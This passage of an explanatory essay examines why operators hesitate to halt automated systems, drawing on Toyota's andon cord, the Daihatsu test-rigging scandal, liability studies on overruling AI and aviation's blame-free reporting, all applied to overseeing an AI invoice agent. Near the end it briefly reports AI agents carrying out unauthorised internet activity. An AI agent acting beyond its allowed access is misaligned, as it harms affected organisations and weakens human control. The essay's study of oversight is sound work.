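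Bob Silva, a team leader from the union faction most critical of the plant, told Adler that managers at first instructed workers to pull the cord for any quality problem. Later, supervisors ran over and pulled it again at once to keep the line going, sometimes without asking what was wrong. Silva guessed that people upstairs were working out who caused the downtime and putting pressure on supervisors. Adler's later interviews suggest that the problem was temporary. The workers' right to pull the cord did not change while it lasted.

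Ford's Dearborn plant shows how the response to a cord pull can disappear permanently. Workers there pulled the cord only twice a week, which the BBC blamed on generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Liker told Graban that Ford had worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years and created team leaders, free of other duties, to answer the cord. Ford's finance department then said it would compare the plant with one that built the same trucks without such leaders, and would abolish the role if the comparison did not show its value. The role went away. Liker believes the approach would have worked with more time, though he admits he can't prove it.

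A company can also have team leaders on paper but none free to come when called. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) quotes a 2019 review by an employee of Hino, a truck maker in the Toyota group, at its plant in West Virginia. The reviewer wrote that the plant was short of staff and that team leaders normally covered a station, so they were "not really available to lead their team". One anonymous review is weak evidence about that plant, but any manager who saves money by putting team leaders to work on the line will have the same problem.

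### The Daihatsu scandal

In April 2023 Daihatsu, Toyota's small-car subsidiary, admitted to rigging crash tests. That December an independent committee reported 174 further irregularities in 25 categories of test, affecting 64 models and three engines, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). Toyota sold 22 of those models under its own name. Daihatsu suspended shipments of every model it was producing.

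The tests were for certification, the government check that a car meets safety and environmental standards. Staff had altered test cars, written false entries in reports and manipulated data, according to an order Japan's transport ministry sent the company in January 2024. In airbag tests for several models, for instance, they used a different control unit from the one in the cars on sale. Fortune (2023) reported that the irregularities went back to 1989 and became more frequent from 2014.

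Manila Bulletin's *Toyota subsidiary to halt shipment of all models over rigged safety tests* (2023) reports that the committee blamed "extreme pressure due to an excessively tight and rigid development schedule", managers' lack of expertise and a workplace in which nobody would have detected cheating. Its chair, Makoto Kaiami, a former senior judge, told reporters that people under pressure to deliver good results could not report problems up the chain of command, according to Carsifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal*. Toyota said it had not known what was happening and regretted that the growing number of models Daihatsu had developed for it since 2013 might have burdened the company.

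Unlike assembly-line workers, these engineers could stop only by announcing that a car would miss its launch date. They had no leader coming to solve the problem within a minute and no stock of finished work to absorb the delay. Falsifying a result kept the car on schedule, and nobody was likely to find out.

Toyota says that nearly all the cars met the legal standards when Daihatsu tested them again, and that an outside testing company confirmed this. The main exception was whether one model's doors would unlock after a side collision. If Toyota is right, honest testing would mostly have produced a pass, and the engineers lacked the time to do it. The committee's account resembles what other investigators found at Hino. *Toyota unit falsified emissions data from at least 2003, probe finds* reports that Hino had falsified emissions data since at least that year, and that the investigators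 described a company in which engineers did not feel able to challenge their superiors. Toyota's principle of stopping at the first defect evidently did not reach everyone in its group who had a problem to report.

### Stop-work policies

Companies in oil, construction and utilities, where crews often have no production line to stop, write the authority to stop work into a policy. Under a typical policy, anyone who sees a hazard may halt the job, whoever is doing it, and the employer then investigates before work resumes. *Stop-work authority*, an article in the American safety magazine *Safety+Health*, adds that the employer should tell the worker what it found and should not simply send in someone else who is willing to do the job.

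Such a policy goes beyond the law. American workers have a right to refuse dangerous work and some protection from retaliation if they do, but not the same protection when they stop other people's work. A worker who halts a colleague's job therefore depends on the employer to keep its promise.

The RAD Group, a Texas consulting firm, polled 2,600 workers in 14 countries. Nearly all said that their workplace had a stop-work policy, but more than 60% said they would not speak up or intervene if they saw something unsafe. Some feared punishment or hostility from colleagues, and others knew that another department would have to speed up to make up the lost production. The magazine that reported the poll does not explain how the firm chose its respondents, and what people say they would do may differ from what they do. Still, because nearly every workplace had a policy, having one cannot explain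 why some workers said they would intervene and most said they would not.

A right to stop work easily becomes a duty. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) notes in its review of earlier research that companies often ask workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work. After an accident, the employer can use the signed pledge to hold the workers responsible for not having stopped. Eric Bertolet, a safety manager in Louisiana, tells Safety+Health "If you see it, you own it", but also warns that stop-work authority can be "an inappropriate shift of responsibility", because employers should not provide unsafe work in the first place.

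Toyota also imposed a duty to stop, and made a point of doing so at NUMMI, but it owed workers support in return. Once a Toyota worker pulls the cord, she has done her part and her leader shares responsibility for the problem, whereas a worker who has signed a pledge may have to recognise the hazard, confront a colleague and defend the decision alone. Graban (2024), in *Psychological Safety*, argues that simply ordering people to speak up can make them more reluctant, because they still decide based on how managers have treated them before.

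Bertolet also thinks that workers should use the authority only when needed, and that frequent use points to a larger problem. This seems to contradict Toyota's practice, which treats a rarely used cord as a cause for concern. Both can be right if stop-work orders are for serious hazards, which ought to be rare, and the cord is for anything out of the ordinary. But if a company has only stop-work orders, its workers have no way to stop over a small doubt, and supervisors who see each stop as a sign of failure have a reason to keep the number low.

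### What researchers saw when people stopped work

Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) asked workers in focus groups what made it easier or harder to stop a job for safety. Their paper's title begins with a worker's remark, *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*. According to Havinga and colleagues, who summarise the study, workers held back when they feared how others would respond, disagreed about the risk, doubted that anyone would believe them or worried about their jobs. Support from managers and the team helped, as did written procedures and stop-work policies, which workers could cite as their reason for stopping. An OpenAI engineer can similarly cite the company's rule when she pauses a training run.

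Greenshields was more sceptical of formal schemes. For his master's thesis, *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work* (2017), he interviewed six people from safety-critical industries in Western Canada. He concluded that the schemes were well meant but became counterproductive, because a formal stop brought bureaucracy and possibly a reprimand. People prevented harm informally instead, for example by telling a co-worker that he was standing in a dangerous place. Six interviews are too few to support the general claim in the title, but the thesis does identify a problem that a policy can easily create. If people have to report each friendly warning as a near miss, they may give fewer warnings.

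Havinga and colleagues watched people at work instead of asking them about it. One of them spent three months studying a water utility, riding along with six crews totalling ten operators who repaired burst mains, leaks and faulty valves. Some operators worked alone with a truck of tools, and others worked in pairs with an excavator. A central office called Schedule & Dispatch sent them from job to job.

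The crews stopped work all the time. Operators working alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs, and more than half of the days he observed included a stop. A crew usually stopped by giving the job back to the dispatchers, with a note on what the next crew would need. The reasons were practical:

- another crew had better tools for the job, or more people;
- the work would outlast the shift;
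- the repair would cut off many customers' water at a busy time, such as dinner;
- the site was inside a railway corridor, and nobody had arranged the required rail observer.

Operators saw handing a job over at the right time as part of being good at their work, not as a safety decision. Newcomers traded rules of thumb for when to do it, and nobody made operators justify a handover. One operator dismissed the company's "zero harm" slogan as a motto, but said that "stopping when you don't feel safe is actually how we do things". Operators also knew of colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue and had not suffered for it.

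Written procedures seldom led to a stop. Crews had to complete a checklist before each hazardous task, and in principle had to cancel the job if they could not meet a requirement. All but one of the crews said that some items were impossible. Crews ticked these items anyway, left them blank or put a cross, then did the work in much the same way. Cancelling would have achieved nothing, because the next crew would have faced the same list with the same tools. The researcher saw only one stop for a reason on the checklist, a missing rail observer, and the operator did not open the checklist that day. He knew the rule and knew that a crew with an observer could do the job more safely.

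Havinga and colleagues conclude that organisations can do more by giving crews another way to complete a job than by writing policies or training people to be assertive. They cite reviews which found that this kind of crew training, common in aviation, makes people more willing to challenge a superior during exercises but has not been shown to make operations safer. They suggest that companies teach handovers as part of the trade, let operators help plan jobs, and set up special crews for awkward cases.

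The study's definition of a stop is broad. It covers any job that a crew did not finish, or considered not finishing, at the planned time with the usual people. That includes putting off a repair until after dinner, which is very different from halting a dangerous operation while a supervisor objects. The crews also found it harder to stop in the cases that matter most. They felt more pressure to carry on when customers had no water, when they had already dug a hole, or when the job was urgent and no other crew was free. Operators at the most remote depot, where people were more likely to learn who had to finish a job they had given up, talked most about the burden on their colleagues. So the study is good evidence that stopping can become routine, but weaker evidence that crews would still stop in an emergency.

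Written authority may still be useful elsewhere. At this utility everybody already knew that they could hand a job back, so a policy had little to add. Weber's workers seem to have been less sure of their position, and having a rule to point to helped them. A policy settles whether a worker may stop, but in the invoice example that was already one of the stronger links in the chain.

### Hospitals

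Hospitals have adopted the principle behind the cord without installing a physical one. Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle uses "patient safety alerts", with which staff report a problem or risk so that the hospital can remove its cause, according to a post linked from Lean Blog's article on the 2,000 pulls. The principle suits medicine because a nurse who is unsure about a dose is in much the same position as a worker who is unsure about a bolt, but with a patient waiting. A rise in alerts would not by itself show that patients were safer. Like a rise in cord pulls, it could mean that staff trusted the system more or that more was going wrong, and only the record of harm to patients could show which.

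Hospitals that copy the factory system can see it fail in the same way. Graban describes a hospital that set up a "stop the line" mechanism for patient safety but connected it to an email inbox or a telephone line that sometimes went to voicemail. A nurse who leaves a message still has the patient in front of her and must decide alone whether to go on. After a few unanswered calls, she has good reason to stop calling.

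### Conditions for using the authority

Prompt help is the condition with the clearest support, since it distinguishes Toyota's cord from Ford's, and Silva complained that it had lapsed at NUMMI. It lets a worker act before she is sure. For the operator who watches the invoice agent at night, it would mean a named colleague who answers within a few minutes and looks at the two payments with her. Suppose this raised the chance that she correctly judges a stop to be justified from 0.6 to 0.8, and the chance that she then makes it from 0.8 to 0.95. The chance of catching the fault would rise from 0.29 to about 0.45, without changing the button or the policy.

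Having another way to finish the job matters most when the work is urgent. The water crews readily handed over jobs when a better-equipped crew was free, and kept going when none was. Daihatsu's engineers had no acceptable way to miss a deadline. If nobody can pay urgent suppliers by hand, the invoice operator will feel the same pressure to continue as a water crew with no one to take over.

The evidence for thanking people who stop work is weaker. Graban and the safety managers in Safety+Health all recommend it, mostly from experience, but no study cited here compared workplaces that do this with workplaces that don't. At the water utility, nobody seems to have made a point of thanking crews for a handover. Colleagues took the operator's word and sent someone else, which may work as well as thanks after a routine stop. After a needless stop, when everyone knows who called for it, thanking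 that person is an easy way for the supervisor to show that they still want workers to call.

Graban suggests that managers ask whether anyone has used the authority to stop in the past month, and what happened to them when they did. Real faults in an AI system may be months apart, so often nobody will have used it. The company can still find out how its people respond by asking an operator to make an unannounced test stop on an ordinary evening, and noting who comes and how long they take.

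## How blame, liability and targets discourage overrides

When the invoice operator halts the agent, the company's log records her name, the time and the suppliers who will be paid late. If she lets it run, the log records nothing unusual, and if the payments later turn out to be wrong, she can point to the vendor that built the agent, the manager who bought it and whoever set its limits. This is partly why a needless stop can have worse consequences for her than the company's stakes would justify, which raises her stop threshold.

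Letting the AI system continue does not always protect an operator from blame. After an accident, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the controls, whether or not that person intervened.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argues that the operator of a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame when the system fails, even if nobody intends it, but this protects the technology at the operator's expense. She uses the term *moral crumple zone* where people hold someone responsible for a system over which that person had only limited control.

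One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, in which operators overrode an automatic safety system. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the reactor's water supply. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the core melted.

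Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline attributed it "primarily" to human error. The presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" it would have been a minor incident. But the plant's managers had known for weeks that a pipe was causing trouble and had kept the reactor running. Two days before the accident, a test had left valves closed that should have been open, and managers had told workers to carry out such tests in a way that saved time and money.

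Elish's term fits this case only in part. The operators controlled the pumps, and leaving them on would probably have prevented most of the damage, but they lacked information about the reactor. The commission also described the underlying problems as systemic and recommended better control-room design, so its account was fairer to the operators than the headlines were. Elish relies largely on press coverage of a few famous accidents, which shows that the pattern occurs but not how often.

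Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. Newspapers blamed the computer, not the technicians. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, after inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. She infers that operators are most at risk of blame just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has examined the system.

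Three Mile Island is a discouraging example for anyone thinking of overriding a machine. In a 1999 documentary, a journalist said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened. Switching off the pumps was a single decision by people in the control room that night, so it was much easier to blame than weeks of neglected maintenance.

### Responsibility has to rest with someone

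People should still be held accountable even though blame is sometimes misplaced. Elish accepts that this is reasonable, because a machine cannot answer to society for what it does. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the "final authority" over its operation, so everyone knows who decides, and the person responsible has real power. Elish finds the Uber operator in Tempe a harder case than the operators at Three Mile Island, because someone who looks at a phone instead of the road has neglected the job she was there to do. Excusing her because Uber's design was poor would give the next operator less reason to watch the road.

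Elish argues that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error rather than the designer's. Days after the Tempe crash, the city's police chief said that Uber "would likely not be at fault". The NTSB's preliminary report, which described Uber's part in the crash, came out two months later.

Spreading responsibility among everyone involved is also risky. When enough people have contributed to a failure, it becomes hard to hold any of them to account, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls the "problem of many hands". It is better to match responsibility to control. The invoice operator should answer for whether she opened the ledger, and the company for whether the ledger showed her anything useful. Laws on stopping AI systems do not help much because, as Perez notes, they rarely specify who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Without such a rule, it is easy to blame the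 nearest person.

### Doctors who overrule the program

Elish wrote about public perceptions and left legal liability aside. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors would judge a doctor who rejected an AI program's advice. American adults read a short story about a woman with ovarian cancer. The program recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A low rating suggests a higher risk of liability.

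*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants and with Germans. The study included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than on juries. The table groups the average ratings from both papers by the dose the patient received.

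| Who rated the doctor | Standard dose, as program advised | Standard dose, against program's advice | Unusual dose, as program advised | Unusual dose, against program's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

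In the 2020 study, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 1.22 points lower if the program had recommended the unusual one, although the treatment and the harm were the same. The penalty for giving the unusual dose against the program's advice was also 1.22 points. By 2023 both penalties had shrunk to 0.42 points among Americans, perhaps because attitudes to AI had changed or because the participants differed. German physicians took off 0.76 points for an unusual dose given against advice. Their 0.24-point penalty for giving the standard dose against advice could be due to chance, as could the German public's 0.07-point penalty for the unusual dose.

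These ratings probably overstate the risk of overruling a program in general. The patient always came to harm, so participants who read that the doctor had rejected the advice also knew that the decision had turned out badly. The experiments included no successful overrides, because a doctor who rejects bad advice and spares the patient does not get sued. Participants also heard no expert witnesses, who would normally argue both sides in an American trial.

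A 2025 study in the journal *NEJM AI* asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the share of jurors who sided with the patient.

| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
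| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Both studies suggest that disagreeing with the AI makes a professional look worse, but they differ on whether agreeing with it helps. Tobia and colleagues concluded that accepting standard advice protects a doctor and that liability law might encourage doctors to use AI. In the radiology study, a radiologist who agreed with the AI did not fare statistically significantly better than one who had no AI.

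Part of the explanation is that Tobia and colleagues did not include a doctor working without a program, so their 1.22-point difference could reflect a reward for agreeing, a penalty for disagreeing or both. The radiology results point mainly to a penalty. Agreement did seem to help once jurors knew the AI's error rate. Bernstein, one of the researchers, says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that the percentages made jurors "more radiologist friendly". Presumably jurors found it easier to forgive a mistake that a usually reliable program had also made.

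The effect of liability also depends on whether the machine has raised an alarm. The radiologist was dismissing an alarm, so fear of a lawsuit would push her to act on more alarms, including false ones. The invoice operator who halts an agent that seems to be working normally is contradicting a machine that has raised no alarm. If the company installed a separate monitor that recommended a halt, the same reluctance to contradict a machine could help her stop the agent, because she would be following advice.

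Radiologists can also reduce the penalty by interpreting a scan before they see the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who rejected an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also interpreted it beforehand. The harm to the patient was the same, but jurors could see that the radiologist had reached an independent view. The invoice operator could get similar protection by recording her view of a payment before she reads the agent's explanation.

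All these people judged invented cases. None of the experiments measured whether doctors at work follow AI advice because they fear being sued.

### Keeping within 1% of the prediction

Even without a lawsuit, an employer can make it risky for staff to depart from a machine's output by measuring how closely they follow it. The best-documented allegation of this concerns nH Predict, a tool used by naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. naviHealth manages rehabilitation after a hospital stay for people on Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the public health insurance for older Americans. The tool compares a patient with a database of earlier patients and predicts how many days of care they will need.

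In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth had told its case managers to keep patients' nursing home stays within 3% of the length the tool projected, and later within 1%. The targets did not account for differences in patients' health, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). Employees who did not keep to the predictions risked losing their jobs, according to STAT's summary in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*.

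Suppose a case manager has 50 patients with a predicted stay of 20 days each, or 1,000 days in total, and her target applies to the whole caseload. Under a 3% target she can approve 30 extra days, and under a 1% target only ten. One patient who recovers slowly could use up the whole allowance. After that, any more extra days she approves count against her, however good her reasons.

UnitedHealth told STAT that the algorithm was merely a guide. It gave a fuller reply in a February 2026 court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*. According to the company, nH Predict helps patients and care teams plan, and its roughly 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals) may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish medical necessity, one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed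 physicians, reviews the patient's records and decides.

Both accounts could be true. A physician may sign every denial while coordinators are under pressure to avoid approving longer stays, the one decision they can make alone. STAT also reported that when employees argued that a patient needed more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. If so, the physicians had the authority to override the tool but seldom used it, which would be hard to tell from an organisation chart.

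Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The judge ruled that federal law barred several claims but let two contract claims proceed. Those two depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims.

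No court has yet decided whether it did. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and medical directors. Those records should give better evidence than any policy of what happened to people who departed from the predictions. The order did not require the company to produce the tool's source code. In August the plaintiffs were opposing UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline. They have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027.

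The "90% error rate" often quoted for nH Predict comes from the plaintiffs, who allege that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 1,000 denials, that would mean two appeals and roughly two reversals, with no information about the other 998. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The newsletter also reports that federal investigators found that 97% of appeals against naviHealth's denials of nursing-home care ended in reversal, compared with about 95% of such appeals generally, so the high rate is not peculiar to naviHealth.

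The court's order cites a Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the company naviHealth and the tool nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth started using both at the same time, we can't tell from the increase which was responsible.

The low number of appeals also affects staff. If the plaintiffs' figure is right, a coordinator will hear about perhaps two in every thousand stays she ends too early, but each longer stay she approves adds to a total that her managers track.

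### Fear and futility

If STAT's account is right, naviHealth's staff had two reasons not to argue for a longer stay: they could lose their jobs, and the physicians would probably side with the algorithm. Graban calls these the "fear factor" and the "futility factor". A worker affected by the second thinks speaking up is "just not worth the effort because nothing ever changes", but isn't afraid to do it. He bases the distinction on experience, without data, but it helps explain why some remedies fail.

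Surveys of silence at work often mix fear of punishment with consideration for colleagues. The 60% of workers who told the RAD Group they would not intervene cited fear of punishment, but also the extra work for another department, which is closer to consideration. A safety manager quoted in Safety+Health added wanting to get the job done and not wanting to contradict a supervisor. The article does not break the 60% down by reason, so it is unclear how many of them would speak up if they were sure they would not be punished.

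The water-utility crews who worked around impossible checklist items are a clearer example of futility. They had little reason to fear stopping the job, but cancelling it would have changed nothing.

Suppose the invoice operator cannot halt the agent herself and has to persuade a manager to do it. She values preventing a bad payment run at 100 units, thinks there is a 20% chance that this run is bad, and expects calling the manager to cause her 10 units of trouble. If the manager acts on 90% of such calls, calling is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 100 = 18 units, so she calls. If he acts on 30%, calling is worth 6 units and she doesn't, though she would if the company halved the trouble to 5 units. If he acts on only 2%, calling is worth 0.4 units, and she will stay silent unless calling is almost no trouble.

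A promise not to punish people therefore works best where managers already respond to what they hear. Where they don't, staff may believe the promise and still say nothing. A manager who always acts on warnings but shouts at whoever gives them will also hear fewer warnings. Graban predicts that a Toyota worker who moved to a plant with managers like that might pull the cord only once.

A company can find out which problem it has by asking staff whether they would get into trouble for raising a concern and whether raising it would change anything. It can check the answers to the second question against its records. If it acted on three of the last 40 concerns, staff who expect nothing to happen are mostly right. The other 37 may have been unfounded, but the people who raised them won't know that unless someone told them.

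## Blame-free reporting of stops and missed stops

An operator who has stopped a system needlessly, or who almost let a fault through, often knows which screen misled her or which alarm nobody believes any more. She will probably keep it to herself if she could lose her job for reporting it. In *blame-free reporting*, an organisation promises not to punish people for errors and near misses that they report honestly. American aviation has had such a system for fifty years.

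### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance on the approach to Washington's Dulles airport, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

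The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted such a system but doubted that people would confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. It therefore asked NASA to run it, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

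1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew sends it to NASA online or by post.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, NASA can alert whoever is able to fix it, without naming the reporter.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify details.
4. NASA returns the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name, as proof that they reported.
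5. Staff remove all other identifying details, put selected reports in a public database and destroy the originals.

The FAA may not ask NASA for anything that would identify the people involved, and NASA may not supply it.

The immunity is narrower than "blame-free" suggests. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she reported the violation within ten days of when she knew, or should have known, about it. This protection does not apply if the violation was deliberate, involved a crime or an accident, or showed that she was not competent to fly, or if the FAA has found her in violation in the previous five years. The FAA gives up little, because without the report it would often never have heard of the mistake.

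ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports since 1976. It received about 400 a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000, although the figure for February 2026 was 8,846. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 250 reports, so most reports are useful mainly as part of a pattern. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, and it concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

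### Denmark's reform

In 1997 freedom-of-information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal what was in its incident reports. A year later it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007). In response, the Danish parliament voted unanimously in 2001 to change the law. Reporting became compulsory, and disclosing a reporter's identity became an offence. In return, people who report within 72 hours are protected from prosecution and discipline, unless the case involves an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.

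Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year of non-punitive reporting, up from 15 the year before, according to GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international group of airlines, regulators and unions. This comparison exaggerates the change. In the same guide, reported cases of aircraft coming too close together roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50, which suggests that the original 15 were all of this kind and that most of the 980 were of kinds nobody had reported before. Pilots' reports, which the aviation authority already collected, rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

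The law made reporting compulsory, confidential and non-punitive at the same time, so these figures can't show which change mattered most. The collapse after 1997 is better evidence for confidentiality, because that was what had changed. Dekker and Laursen also describe reports elsewhere falling sharply or stopping once court proceedings threatened to expose the people who filed them.

The Danish reports also led to a visible improvement. They showed that private pilots were entering runways without permission, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout, and the authority ran a campaign about it in autumn 2002. Reported cases in private flying rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, perhaps because the campaign made people notice them, then fell to 9 by 2006. People were still filing about 3,700 reports a year on average, so the fall is unlikely to be due to people not reporting.

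Reporting can still have consequences for the reporter. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, investigators may give management a controller's name if the report shows diminished competence, and the employer may then retrain the controller or take them off some positions. These measures are not meant to punish, but the controller may still experience them as punishment.

### Why more reports can mean a safer unit

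Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises a 1996 study of eight hospital units in two hospitals by Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson. Units where staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected drug errors, with a correlation of 0.74. Edmondson had set out to show that well-led units make fewer errors. Medical investigators counted errors for six months from patients' charts, daily visits and confidential reports, and found between 2.3 and 23.7 per 1,000 patient days.

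Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. The coaching score had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 with errors that investigators also found in the charts, which could be due to chance. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates. A nurse in one of the punitive units told the researchers, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*.

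Suppose one team supervising an invoice agent misses 40 faults a year and reports 10% of them, while another misses 20 and reports 60%. Their manager receives four reports from the first team and twelve from the second, and may conclude that the second misses three times as many faults when it misses half as many. But a team that missed 120 faults and reported 10% would also send him twelve reports. Edmondson acknowledged that her study had this problem, because it could not separate the errors people made from the errors they detected. It also covered only eight units, and 45% of the staff she surveyed did not reply. A company that plants faults in its ledger has an advantage, because it knows how many of them there were to find.

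### Where just culture draws the line

The psychologist James Reason argues in his foreword to the GAIN guide that "no-blame" policies did not deal with people who knowingly and repeatedly do dangerous things, and offered no way to tell culpable acts from innocent ones. A *just culture* protects people who make honest mistakes but still penalises recklessness and deliberate harm. Reason says that aviation organisations that have drawn this line judge only about 10% of the actions contributing to bad events to be culpable.

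| Conduct | Example with the invoice agent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Error | She approves the wrong batch because two batches look alike | Change the screen |
| Risk-taking | She skips a check that everybody skips, believing it is safe | Coach everyone, managers included, and ask whether the check is needed |
| Recklessness | She knows the agent is paying the wrong accounts and approves the batch anyway so that she can go home | Sanction |

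It is harder to decide whether to punish someone for failing to notice a risk they should have noticed. GAIN calls this negligence and would not punish it, arguing that people can't be deterred from taking a risk they don't know about. The American Law Institute, which drafts model laws, has argued that the threat of punishment gives people a reason to take more care before they act. It may do so, but it also gives them a reason to stay silent afterwards, and a company that relies on reports to find its faults loses more from their silence than it gains from their care.

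### An alarm that had been false fifty times

Suppose a monitor has flagged an AI agent's payments fifty times, and every alarm has been false. The operator glances at the fifty-first alarm and dismisses it, and the company loses $5 million.

Given the company's stakes, she should halt the agent if the chance of a real fault is above about 1%. If 8% of the monitor's alarms were real, fifty false alarms in a row would happen less than 2% of the time, so she had good reason to think the real share was lower. But if 1% were real, a run like that would happen about 60% of the time, so she couldn't tell from the record whether the chance that the fifty-first alarm was real was above or below the threshold. Dismissing it was a defensible judgement, even though it turned out badly.

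GAIN reproduces a set of questions that Reason devised for such cases. In this case, the operator did not intend the harm and was not drunk. If a written rule required a stop at every alarm, she knowingly broke it, but the next question is whether the rule was workable. Following it would already have cost the company $2.5 million in needless stops. If her managers knew she was dismissing alarms and welcomed the savings, they had accepted the practice.

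Her manager should next apply the *substitution test*, which means judging whether an equally competent and well-motivated colleague would have done the same. The manager should describe the case to several colleagues without telling them how it ended, because knowing about the $5 million would make the alarm seem more convincing. If most of them would have dismissed the alarm, she is probably blameless. But the members of a team can all drift into the same bad habit and then clear one another, so the manager should also ask why nobody repaired or replaced the monitor despite its repeated false alarms.

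The answer would be different if she had opened the ledger, seen the duplicates and dismissed the alarm to avoid an argument. If the company would have praised her for ignoring a fifty-first false alarm but sacks her because this one was real, it is punishing her for bad luck.

### Two objections

Blame-free rules can protect powerful people as well as operators. OpenAI explained some of its agents' unauthorised activity on the internet by saying that models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied", as quoted in Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026). The statement does not identify who should have applied them. If blame-free rules forbid asking, they give the most protection to the people who chose the restrictions, who usually have more time and authority than a night-shift operator.

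The aviation systems limit this danger by protecting only individuals who report, and only when there has been no accident. A company could go further and restrict the promise to people acting under pressure, leaving decisions about budgets, staffing and access open to ordinary scrutiny. This works only if someone other than the managers concerned applies the rule.

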